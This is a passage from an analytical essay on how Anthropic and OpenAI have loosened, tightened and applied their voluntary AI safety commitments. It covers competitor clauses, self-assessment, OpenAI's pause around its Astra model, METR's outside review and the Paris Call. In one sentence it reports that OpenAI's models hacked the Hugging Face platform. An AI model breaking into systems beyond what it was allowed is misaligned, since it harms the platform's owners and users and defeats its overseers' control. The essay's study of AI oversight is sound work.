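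The table shows only changes that loosened the companies' commitments. Anthropic has also tightened some of its commitments. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. Since July, the company has had to disclose when it redacts a risk report.

Some of the reasons for changing voluntary commitments are good, but Anthropic's timing in May 2025 was questionable. It narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The change may have been correct on the merits, but outsiders can't tell whether a company has reconsidered its standard or was going to miss it.

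#### If a competitor goes ahead

The most important change is that Anthropic's safeguards now depend more on what its rivals do. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling up AI recklessly. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the strictest safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

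Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are containing the risk, but it has not yet contained it as well as they have. If three companies have similar models and one is careless, neither condition holds, so the policy requires no delay. The race models predict the most danger in this situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not committed to doing so.

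The company's reasoning is close to that of the race models. It argues that if careful developers stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, concludes that honesty about such limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

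OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the rival. These conditions limit what OpenAI can do, but the last one permits weaker safeguards when the rival is less careful. Fortune (2025) noted that the clause could extend even to models with "critical" risk.

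#### Vague wording and self-assessment

Precise promises are easier to break. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and that tests in one area were not designed to show the required safety margin, a sixfold buffer between current models and dangerous ones (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the testing interval and replaced the buffer with a general duty to estimate future progress. The company said the science of testing was too immature for such numbers, which is probably true, but the old wording allowed it to find and report its own shortfall. A promise to provide a "strong argument" that a risk is under control sets no comparable deadline.

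Both companies also judge for themselves whether they have met their standards. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone they appoint makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each risk report. The board and the trust must also approve it if the company's case rests heavily on risks that other developers already create.

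Self-assessment can fail even when a company is honest. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity commentary on the company's report of the same name, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is the best test so far of whether such a policy can slow a company down. In its framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls.

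Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. For two weeks, the company had stopped one kind of training on models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It estimated that new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored, and said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also planned to revise the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and the company released the model two days later.

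No law required this pause, so the framework evidently had some effect. But OpenAI had just learned that its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said the measures were not simply a reaction to that breach. It is hard to know how much OpenAI would have done without the bad publicity. The company also wrote the threshold itself, and in less than four weeks it decided that Astra had crossed it, specified the safeguards and judged them sufficient.

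### What METR found at Anthropic

Outsiders can rarely compare a company's public assessment with its private one. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, could do so in 2026 because Anthropic shared the private version of its August risk report and other internal data.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company counts it as crossed if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate and AI plausibly explains much of the increase. The public report described a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that the private version put Anthropic's central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated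 a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public report therefore understated the acceleration, though by omitting a doubt rather than giving a false number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models were low in mid-July, but disagrees about the threshold, which METR thinks Anthropic had plausibly crossed by then. In May, METR (2026) had found that the evidence in Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

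The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters under Anthropic's policy. Once a model crosses the threshold, the company must obtain a full outside review of any risk report it has heavily redacted, and its promises about competitors begin to apply. Anthropic itself decides whether these duties, its strictest, have started. In this case it invited METR in without waiting for the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

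*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, given what the race models predict about rivals who know each other's progress, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR could at least say that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them.

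OpenAI has begun something similar. It announced in November 2026 that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

### The case for voluntary promises

The clearest advantage of voluntary commitments is speed. Anthropic and OpenAI both had safety policies in 2023, while the EU's rules for high-risk systems will start to apply in December 2027. A company can also correct a bad rule in weeks, while a legislature might take years to amend a statute. When Anthropic found that testing every three months produced worse tests, it changed the interval.

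Other companies and lawmakers can then copy what works. OpenAI acknowledged that it had modelled some of its reports on Anthropic's, and California later made publishing a safety framework a legal duty. In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for the new one.

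The two documents remain separate, though, and Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate papers. A company can therefore put its more ambitious promises in a document that no regulator enforces and limit the other to what the law requires. It is then free to experiment, but also to retreat from those promises.

Voluntary reports can also reveal a good deal. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he was at first sceptical of the company's reports but changed his mind because Anthropic volunteered much new information in the August one, some of it alarming. Critics could point to the gap in the filters only because the company had admitted it. If public criticism falls mainly on companies that disclose their failures, other companies learn not to disclose theirs.

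### The Paris Call and Amodei's proposal

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

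The Paris Call repeats two weaknesses of earlier promises. A company that skips an outside test can say that the test wasn't appropriate. Google, Meta, the United States and China also did not sign, so any restraint would put the signatories at a disadvantage to some of their strongest competitors. The shared alerts are more promising, because a warning about an attack helps the company that receives it and requires relatively little of the sender.

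Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for binding rules the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The proposal fits Anthropic's policy, because the company says it can't hold back alone and so has a reason to want a law that applies to all developers.

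It may also have a commercial reason. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). The fixed costs of regulation favour large companies. If assessments and tests cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion pays 0.1% of its revenue, and one with $100 million pays 20%.

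The strength of the objection depends on the law's details. Amodei's rules would cover only the most advanced developers, and few small companies can afford to train models at that level anyway. The waiting period would probably hurt the leader most, because rivals could use the time to catch up. The objection would be stronger if the law exempted models already on the market, because today's leaders could keep selling them while new competitors paid for the tests.
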